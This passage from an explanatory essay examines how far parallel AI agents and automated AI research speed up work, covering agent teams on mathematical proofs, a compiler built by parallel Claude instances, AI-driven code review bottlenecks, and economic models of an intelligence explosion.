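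The October papers don't give a measured speedup either. Measuring one would require timing the same list with different numbers of instances. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI would have to run teams of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents several times each, with the same model and hints, which would be expensive. Company executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Euler problem would be a cheaper test.

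What the agents started with is also disputed. OpenAI launched them after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It later learned that the rumours were about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a version of the Euler problem that includes an outside force. Buckmaster alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the pair's work had influenced the proof, although the two approaches to Navier–Stokes are similar. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

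Buckmaster and Alpöge credit the basic idea of their work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had been constructing such breakdowns for several years. Whoever is right about September, the 88 hours cover only the last part of a much longer effort. Even a rumour that a problem is solvable can save a team a lot of searching, because the team then knows which problem to work on.

### Proofs that a computer can check

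A person or a program has to pick out the correct results from thousands of attempts. If a mathematician needs two days to check a manuscript, ten mathematicians would need 144 working days to check the 722 manuscripts, however fast the agents wrote them. If a proof is written in Lean, a program checks it instead and accepts it only if every step follows. Separate machines can check thousands of these proofs at once. A company can therefore run as many attempts as it can afford, because wrong attempts use computing but take none of a mathematician's time.

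A checker could also make it easier to divide a single problem. An agent can use a teammate's intermediate result without reading the proof, as long as it knows what the result states and that the checker has accepted it. The statement works like the interface of one of Parnas's modules. A checker also doesn't share the model's blind spots, which might lead another copy of the model to approve a false step. In the Navier–Stokes run, however, the Lean version came after the agents had found their proof, so the checker probably doesn't explain much of their speed.

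A company blog post by noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, discusses results that OpenAI published in August 2026 and points out that a person must still read and judge each formal statement. The checker would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement. But reading ten statements is far less work than reading the 249 pages that OpenAI published. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the token cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, so a few days of an expert's time could easily cost more than the search.

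Some of the October results had no formal version, and Chen reports that OpenAI warned these might contain errors. The company withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

### Sixteen agents stuck on one bug

A computer can check software by running tests, but this is a weaker check because the tests cover only what somebody thought to include. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes what a team of agents at Anthropic could do with tests to guide it. Sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates C code into instructions for a processor. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating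 system.

Carlini's agents had no leader and no way to message one another. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, the second had to choose another. In the experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues, the self-organised teams that overwrote each other's functions had no such system for claiming tasks. Carlini's agents still ran into frequent conflicts when they merged their changes, but they could resolve them.

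At first the work was easy to divide because there were many separate tests, and each agent picked a different failing test. When the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. Then they moved on to the Linux kernel and got stuck. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

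Carlini solved this by changing the test. GCC, an established compiler, could already compile the whole kernel. The new test used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in those remaining files. If it failed, an agent could recompile some of them with GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents working on different files then found and fixed different bugs. Later they also had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

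The agents' compiler had many bugs from the start, but the old test exposed them one at a time, a problem Brooks knew from debugging. The new test exposed many at once, which shortened the critical path without adding workers. But a person had to think of the new test, and it required a finished compiler for comparison, which a team building something entirely new wouldn't have.

Training also took time. Each session began in a fresh environment with no memory of the project, and the agents spent significant time orienting themselves, even though Carlini had told them to keep extensive notes for their successors. With nearly 2,000 sessions in two weeks, a newcomer joined the project about every ten minutes. Copying an existing agent's full context might have avoided some of this training, but Carlini's system didn't do that.

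Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the feedback the agents received, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, and the compiler still produced slow code. Chris Lattner, who created the programming language Swift, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One lesson Willison (2026) takes from the review is that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates implementation.

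### Reviewers with twice the work

In most companies, a colleague reviews a programmer's changes before they become part of the product. The programmer submits the changes as a *pull request*, a proposal to add them to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at a company that ordered its programmers to double their output with AI.

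In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and found that the average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of this increase may have other causes than AI. A more cautious estimate, which compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI and adjusts for changes that affected everyone, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

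The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer commented on roughly as many pull requests as before, and the rest of the increase got either an approval without comment or no human review. If the company had required human comments on the same share of pull requests as before, its output could have grown by about two-thirds instead of tripling.

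Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first change to merge. At the worst point they took more than 114 hours, and in 2026 they still took more than about 73. Waiting times across all pull requests came down again because more pull requests skipped careful review.

For a single change, review can start only after the code is written. Across the company, review is a bottleneck, like the dryer in the laundry example. Several reviewers can work at the same time, and adding more would help once they had learned the code, but writing code faster only lengthens the queue of changes waiting for review.

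It is unclear whether the lighter review did any harm. The share of changes that were later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss defects that surface slowly and code that gradually becomes harder to change.

Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, but at times fewer than 30% of those from developers who ran fleets of agents. The review rate for these same developers was only about 50% before agents were common, so habit explains part of the gap. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most open-source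 pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review.

### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on their own. Together they raised the number of commits, a common measure of coding activity, by 180%, but the number of projects rose by about 50% and the number of releases by 30%.

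Amdahl's law gives one way to read these numbers. Suppose coding took a share p of the time needed for a release, AI made coding 2.8 times as fast, and everything else took as long as before. If the whole job became 1.3 times as fast, then

1/1.3 = (1 − p) + p/2.8

which gives p ≈ 0.36. Coding would have taken about 36% of the time, and even instant coding would make releases only about 1.6 times as fast.

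This is an illustration, because a developer who makes 2.8 times as many commits hasn't necessarily done the old coding work in 1/2.8 of the time. The answer also depends on the measure of activity. Demirer and colleagues didn't measure the effect of independent agents on releases, since these agents can't release software themselves, so a fairer comparison leaves independent agents out of the coding figures too.

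| Measure of coding | Increase | Implied share of time | Speedup if coding were instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits, all tools | 2.8 times | 36% | 1.6 |
| Commits, without independent agents | 2.4 times | 40% | 1.7 |
| Lines of code, without independent agents | 10.7 times | 25% | 1.3 |

Developers with AI may also put more into each release, much as Gustafson's engineers took on larger problems. A release with twice as many improvements still counts as one, so the 30% may understate what the developers gained. Some of the increase in activity may have little to do with AI, because people often adopt a new tool when they are about to work more. Developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23% more commits in the long run.

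Demirer and colleagues prefer a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with more human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for effort at later stages. Under the values they fitted to autocomplete, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of releases by only about 9% if later effort stayed the same. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, which suggests that these agents also help at later stages.

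Releasing an app doesn't guarantee users either. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly stable between 2024 and 2025. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

### Does AI make large human teams less efficient?

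Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that human judgment sets the limit. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, and for some fraction of them, called the novelty, the AI can't infer what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, check the output and correct errors. Better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but doubling the size of the task still doubles the total effort. Liang acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the assumptions.

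The model has a version for teams, in which n people each work with AI agents:

completion time = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

E is the size of the task, c the human work per unit, and β the effort needed to coordinate people. τ is how much AI multiplies each person's output, and γ is the effort needed to combine that output with everyone else's. As in the pairwise model of communication, the curve falls and then rises as the team grows.

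For a task of size 5,000, Liang sets c to 1, β to 0.5 and γ to zero without AI. With AI that multiplies output by ten, c falls to 0.1 and γ rises to 0.1. The best team shrinks from 100 people to 18, and its completion time falls from 100 to about 55. Liang concludes that AI makes large teams less efficient. To test this conclusion, the last column of the table shows the results for teams with AI when γ is zero.

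| People | Without AI | With AI | With AI, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 65 | 55 |
| 18 | 287 | 55 | 37 |
| 32 | 172 | 64 | 32 |
| 67 | 108 | 108 | 41 |
| 100 | 100 | 155 | 55 |

In one sense the claim is true but harmless. With AI, the share of time a team of ten spends on coordination rises from 1% to 23% because the other work has shrunk so much, but the team still finishes nearly eight times sooner.

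In Liang's example, AI slows down only teams of more than 67 people. If γ is zero, AI speeds up teams of every size, although the best team size still shrinks to about 32. Liang chose the value of γ for illustration and didn't measure it.

The study by He and colleagues partly supports the idea that more output means more work for others, since the load on each reviewer doubled. Yet a company with several hundred engineers tripled its pull requests. Its code was spread over more than 1,000 repositories by 2026, so most engineers probably never had to fit their work together with that of most colleagues. Liang's formula assumes that everyone's output burdens everyone else, which describes one tightly connected project better than a whole company.

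Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer also recommends smaller teams, but the study behind that advice measured individual developers. None of these studies compared large and small teams on similar work with and without AI. The best team size could plausibly be smaller if AI reduces the work left for people, but the evidence doesn't show that AI slows large teams down.

Liang makes an exception for work that a machine can check, such as mathematics, and this exception turned out to be important. Liang also predicted that AI would be "mediocre at pushing the frontier", six months before the Navier–Stokes proof. The model's prediction that adding agents doesn't speed up new insights is harder to judge without a run that used fewer agents.

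### Letting AI do the reviewing

If human review is the bottleneck, a company could let AI do it, and much of this shift has already happened. The company that He and colleagues studied used AI reviewers on 84% of its pull requests by April 2026. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their reviews, though only 13 to 23% let it generate review comments autonomously.

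Speeding up the work other than coding could bring a large gain. In the Amdahl illustration, coding takes 36% of the time and everything else takes 64%. Making coding 2.8 times as fast gives an overall speedup of 1.3. If AI also made everything else twice as fast, the speedup would be 2.2, which is more than instant coding alone could achieve. Demirer and colleagues see the bottleneck shifting because newer tools take over later stages of the work. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits.

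But an AI reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both are copies of one model. Using a different model, or tests like Carlini's comparison with GCC, would reduce this risk. Carlini still warns that with autonomous agents it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done.

Reviewers also decide whether a change is worth having, because a change can work correctly and still not be worth having. An AI could also decide this if the owner has stated clearly enough what the product should do. Liang objects that people often discover what they want only when they see a proposal. In that case, somebody still has to look at the result, though perhaps once per feature rather than once per pull request.

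Skipping human review can also cause delays later, because a company could lose the days it saves on each review to repairs. The number of changes reversed within a few months is a poor predictor of whether this will happen.

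## Would many AI researchers speed up AI research in proportion?

AI companies also use agents to develop better AI, and several aim to automate this research completely. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers on the computing power it has now. Such companies employ thousands, so the research workforce could grow about a thousandfold. If progress sped up in proportion, a year's worth would take about nine hours. Economists and forecasters who model AI research generally expect a much smaller speedup, but its size depends on a number for which they have little evidence.

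### The parallel exponent

Most of their models adapt an equation for economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

pace of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

where R is research effort, A is the level of AI technology and δ is a constant. The number λ is the *parallel exponent*. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number raises the pace by only 41%, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The other exponent, β, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

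Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set λ to 0.6 and say in a footnote that they know of no good evidence about its value. Greenblatt and Lifland assume about 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 researchers but only 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000, to allow for worse crowding in a larger workforce. A commenter on their essay uses 0.4, about the harshest penalty the commenter had heard of, and tentatively attributes it to studies of software engineering. The table shows how many times faster research would go at these values and at 0.75, a slightly milder penalty.

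| λ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 63 |
| 0.7 | 5.0 | 126 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 178 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 |

The speedups for λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.75 differ by a factor of about two with ten times as many researchers, and by a factor of 11 with a thousand times as many. There is no data from real companies at that larger scale. According to figures Tadepalli cites, OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year, which comes to twelvefold in three years. Using the same λ for a thousandfold increase means assuming that crowding doesn't get worse as researchers are added.

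Past growth doesn't determine λ either, because the data only give its ratio to β. Suppose AI technology and research effort have grown at the same steady rate. In this model, λ then equals β, but the history fits perfectly whether both are 0.4 or both are 0.8. If the workforce suddenly grew a thousandfold, research would go 16 times faster with the first pair of values and 251 times faster with the second.

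The ratio of λ to β helps determine whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does the research. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. If their number grows in step with the technology, progress accelerates when the ratio is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, while Tadepalli's comparison includes an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess. An *intelligence explosion*, in which AI greatly accelerates its own development, is therefore possible even with a low λ if β is lower still, though the acceleration would build up slowly. Under the median assumptions of Davidson and Houlden, which also account for limited computing power, each doubling of software quality initially takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

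### A power law has no ceiling

Trammell objects to the form of the equation, whatever the value of λ. Doubling a factory's machines and workers can at least double its output, but doubling a laboratory's staff may only produce the same paper twice, and the second copy is nearly worthless. The usual model allows for some duplication, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

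Trammell argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. But under the equation, if the present staff would need a year, about 630 billion times as many engineers would finish in ten minutes, even with λ at 0.4.

Trammell proposes that effective research effort equals the number of researchers available or the number that current tools can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. Trammell uses the term *parallelization technology* for tools that help divide research, carry out the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of a factory would count, since engineers could test many changes at once, and so would Anthropic's agent teams.

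A ceiling of this kind is easy to miss because measurements of workforces too small to exceed it would still fit the power law. Suppose a company's tools can support at most ten times its present staff and λ is 0.4. Ten times as many researchers would speed up progress 2.5-fold, as the power law predicts. Increasing the staff a thousandfold would still give only a 2.5-fold speedup, rather than the predicted 16-fold.

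The ceiling can rise as tools improve, so the outcome depends on how quickly it does. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual model's conclusions stand.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

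A simplified example shows how narrow the margins can be. Suppose that to keep the growth rate steady, research effort must double each time the frontier doubles. Suppose also that the number of AI researchers doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of the frontier, and that λ is 0.6. The table shows how the growth rate changes as the frontier advances tenfold, once the company has more researchers than its tools can absorb. In the first row, the ceiling rises fast enough to keep up with the number of researchers.

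| Doublings of the ceiling for each doubling of the frontier | Change in the growth rate |
|---|---|
| 1.2 or more | rises 32% |
| 1.1 | rises 15% |
| 1 | stays the same |
| 0.8 | falls 24% |

The last row goes beyond Trammell's three cases. If tools for parallel work improve too slowly, progress slows even though the company has more researchers than it can use.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reaches an outcome like Trammell's third case for a different reason. Automation shortens each round of improvement until rounds run at machine speed. The growth rate climbs during this phase, then levels off at a very high value because the rounds can't get any shorter.

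Trammell is right that a power law can't hold without limit, but doesn't establish how many researchers it would take to reach that limit. If a million AI researchers could work productively with today's tools, the usual model would be accurate enough for the next few years. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers limited progress more. If so, we can learn little from the historical record about what happens when researchers are plentiful. Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, and mainly disputes how confidently anyone can predict when.

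### Why AI research has a ceiling at all

Trammell shows that a company couldn't run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, no matter how many chips it had. Even if each number inside a model could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion of them would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results.

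Each experiment also takes time. Many of the computations in training a model must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't shorten each one in proportion. The longest step appears to be the final training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. If a new model takes a year to develop and three months of that is a training run of fixed length, unlimited researchers could make development at most four times as fast.

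A company that learns to train models more efficiently can finish training sooner instead of building a stronger model. Davidson and Houlden test this by requiring training time to halve whenever software progress doubles in speed. They had estimated that software quality must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, and shortening the runs requires one more doubling. This barely changed their forecast, which gives a chance of a little under 60% that automated research will compress at least three years of AI progress into one. The calculation assumes that efficiency gains convert smoothly into shorter runs. Chan and colleagues note that companies can also keep improving an existing model without retraining it, but they know of no direct evidence on how far either method could go.

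Trammell's other bottleneck is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can make plans that don't overlap and learn from one another's results. Trammell expects automation to greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together, but a one-time increase would still leave a limit on that number. According to one reply to Greenblatt and Lifland, a thousand AI research groups might produce the same 20 insights 50 times over.

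The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that adding agents gets through many problems faster but helps much less with harder ones, and that in experiments this benefit levels off far sooner than models of an intelligence explosion assume. He then extends the experimental curves to a billion agents, which is at least as large a leap as the one he criticises. The experimental curves also show how many hard problems a group of agents solves, whereas the models' curves show how quickly a research programme advances, so the two aren't directly comparable. Naam acknowledges that the data are thin and that newer results could change his conclusions.

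### Numbers and ability

The usual equation also treats having more researchers as a substitute for having more able ones. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same objection applies to a million copies of a model that can't do part of the job.

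Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. As AI takes over more tasks, the human researchers concentrate on the rest. Let a be the share of tasks that AI can do, and let σ measure how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Even with an unlimited supply of AI labour, research effort can then grow at most by a factor of

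(1/(1 − a))^(1/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0, so that no task can make up for another, the maximum speedup is 1/(1 − a). This is the limit from Amdahl's law, with the work left to people as the serial share. Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61 allows much larger gains.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum growth in research effort, σ = 0 | Maximum growth in research effort, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
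| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 370 |

The 26% figure comes from an Anthropic report, cited by Chan and colleagues, that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The work AI already completes isn't quite the same as the work it could do, so the first row is only a rough guide. If the share keeps growing at close to that pace, this ceiling will soon be much higher. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies a similar approach to fields from cancer treatment to software design, and also finds that the result depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

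Tadepalli doesn't think tasks that only humans can do are the most likely obstacle. In simulations based on recent trends, with inputs varied across the range of published estimates, an explosion driven by software alone occurred in 49% of cases. In 80% of cases, the tighter limit was efficiency, which determines how much AI labour a company can get from its chips, rather than the range of tasks AI could do. The 49% figure is not a forecast, and it doesn't account for the computing power that experiments need.

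### Three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland base their case for a large speedup on three imaginary AI companies with the same total amount of computing. The table gives this amount in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
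| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | typical after rapid hiring | equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would match all of SlowCorp's progress within about five weeks, a tenth of its year. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they expect AutomatedCorp to progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about 20 times.

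They shrink the workforce only fivefold but grow it fiftyfold because they anticipate the objection that crowding gets worse as a workforce grows. They use an exponent of 0.7 for the cut and 0.3 for the increase, so the cut slows research by a factor of about three and the increase speeds it up by about the same factor.

Greenblatt and Lifland also ask why today's companies should happen to be at the point where extra thinking stops helping. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people, and had no researchers better than our median, would see NormalCorp as we see AutomatedCorp. A sceptic among them could use the same argument to predict that NormalCorp would achieve little more than they do. Greenblatt and Lifland see no reason to trust the human sceptic more than the alien one without an independent way to tell how close AI research is to the point where more thinking stops helping.

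Even if their guess is right, the speedup is far less than proportional. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp and 50 times as long to think, or 2,500 times as much thinking. A speedup of 10 to 20 times corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3 to 0.4, before counting the greater ability of its staff. Davidson and Houlden arrive at a similar figure. Their median estimate is that 30 copies of each researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, would do 900 times as much thinking but make software progress only 8 times as fast.

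The most damaging replies to Greenblatt and Lifland concern SlowCorp, which has 625,000 chips per researcher. One reader asks what anybody would do with so many. Existing research methods developed in companies with far fewer chips per person, so SlowCorp would struggle partly because it had the wrong methods. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have put much more effort into automating its experiments. On this view, the comparison exaggerates how much SlowCorp loses from a lack of thinking time, and therefore how much AutomatedCorp would gain from having more. The reader had no idea how well a better-adapted SlowCorp would do, so the comparison has no baseline figure.

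Another reader raised the issue of hardware. A leading company's training run takes longer than a week, and ten times as many chips generally don't make it ten times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore such differences. That is fair in a thought experiment about labour, but it leaves out one of the main things that could hold AutomatedCorp back.

Another suggestion was to diagram the dependencies between discoveries and compare the diagram's width with its depth. If it is deep and narrow, extra researchers soon run out of separate things to do. A defender of the original argument expected to learn more from how companies already divide AI research and from what economists have found in other fields. But a diagram of real discoveries would give the total work and the critical path, and therefore an upper limit on the speedup. Intuitions about imaginary companies and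 exponents estimated in other fields cannot give that limit.

### Computing power for experiments

Adding researchers doesn't add chips for testing their ideas. According to an estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a thousand times as many researchers share the same chips, each has a thousandth as much computing.

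Davidson and Houlden include this limit by giving thinking and experiments equal weight. In their simple version,

pace of progress ∝ N^(λ/2) × C^(1/2)

where N is the number of researchers and C is the computing power for experiments. With λ at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in researchers now gives a speedup of 8 instead of 63. With λ at 0.4, it gives 4 instead of 16.

AI researchers also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose a company divides a fixed supply of chips between AI researchers and experiments. Under the same formula, it makes the fastest progress when 37.5% of the chips run researchers. Raising that share to 90% gives it 2.4 times as many researchers but nearly halves the pace. The pace rises and then falls as researchers join, much as in Brooks's fourth curve, although nobody in this example spends time coordinating. Companies are already shifting chips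 toward AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The equal weights are an assumption and may overstate the importance of chips. In interviews for the AI 2027 scenario, which Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought that with a tenth of the computing power they would progress 40% more slowly. If progress follows a power law, that implies an exponent of about 0.22 for computing power rather than 0.5. However, the researchers were guessing at the effect of having fewer chips, not of having a vast workforce share the same chips.

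Chips would matter much more if useful experiments had to be nearly as large as the final training run. Experiments at that scale have become more expensive as training runs have grown, and companies may not be able to afford more of them than before. Chan and colleagues report that, based on limited data, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to training runs. They consider it unclear whether experiments have to grow this way, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests.

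Participants in the discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland disagree about whether AI researchers could rely on small experiments. One suggests that they could aim for a smaller model, such as one that takes about a thousandth as much computing as the largest, and run many experiments near that size. The participant estimates that this would set them back the equivalent of about four years of algorithmic progress, which a fast enough research programme would soon recover. Another doubts that experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, could have led to today's reasoning models, because they weren't capable enough for the methods behind reasoning models to show any benefit.

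Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, raises the related problem of discoveries that help only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind most language models. A researcher who could run only small experiments might reject such an idea after testing it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which better algorithms stop helping once their quality exceeds the computing available for training. If training computing is fixed at 100 units, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also point out that researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because their companies kept buying more chips. With a fixed supply, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale.

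Use of agents has so far grown much faster than the number of experiments. Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. A shortage of chips could explain this, or the agents could have used most of their tokens on other work. The figures don't show whether the agents helped researchers choose better experiments.

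Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the process to sustain itself. They use an index of AI capabilities on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, and calculate that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help 16 points earlier, their productivity rose by 9% per point. A rise of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, which would put the true figure further below the threshold, but they also see the effect growing with newer models.

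### A test with NanoGPT

Trammell suggests using NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, for the experiment with growing groups of agents and a fixed period. The agents would try to make the program more efficient. Each trial would be cheap compared with research on a leading model, and the result is easy to measure by timing whether the program reaches the required quality sooner.

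The experimenter has to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of the problem getting harder. If every group works for the same fixed period, a large group soon uses up the easy improvements and spends the remaining time on harder ones, which makes parallel work look less useful than it is. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same target avoids this. If 10 agents need eight days and 100 agents need two, the larger group is four times as fast, which gives a λ of 0.6. Under the usual model, going from 100 to 1,000 agents would bring the same fourfold gain. If Trammell's ceiling lies between those sizes, the gain will be smaller, and if coordination overhead keeps growing, the group of 1,000 could be slower than the group of 100.

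The experimenter should run the test once with a fixed number of chips for each agent and once with a fixed number for the whole group. If adding agents keeps speeding up the work only when each agent has its own chips, the limit is computing power rather than coordination. Repeating both versions with better coordination tools would show how easily a company can raise the ceiling, which is what distinguishes Trammell's three cases.

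Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 study by the evaluation organisation METR that applied a measure of optimization ability, called the expenditure horizon, to NanoGPT. λ can't be estimated from spending alone, because the same budget can pay for one agent working for a hundred days or a hundred agents working for one day. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest tests inside AI companies. The best would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which is expensive with human researchers but cheaper with AI agents. The cheapest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

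Trammell's companion paper suggests that the history of NanoGPT could provide evidence without any new experiment. Separate teams could have found past improvements at the same time if those improvements work independently, but researchers probably had to find them in order if each was useful only in combination with earlier ones. For example, if there were 40 improvements that each took one researcher a week, and the longest chain of dependent improvements had eight, a team of any size could have found them at most five times as fast as a single researcher.

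A value of λ from NanoGPT might not apply to research on the largest models. Experiments on NanoGPT are cheap and give results quickly, and everyone agrees on what counts as an improvement. An AI company has to decide which abilities its next model should have, and may not learn whether a method works until an expensive training run ends. Adding agents could therefore help more on NanoGPT than in a company's own research. If extra agents stopped helping at a few hundred even on NanoGPT, forecasts based on millions of AI researchers would be hard to defend.
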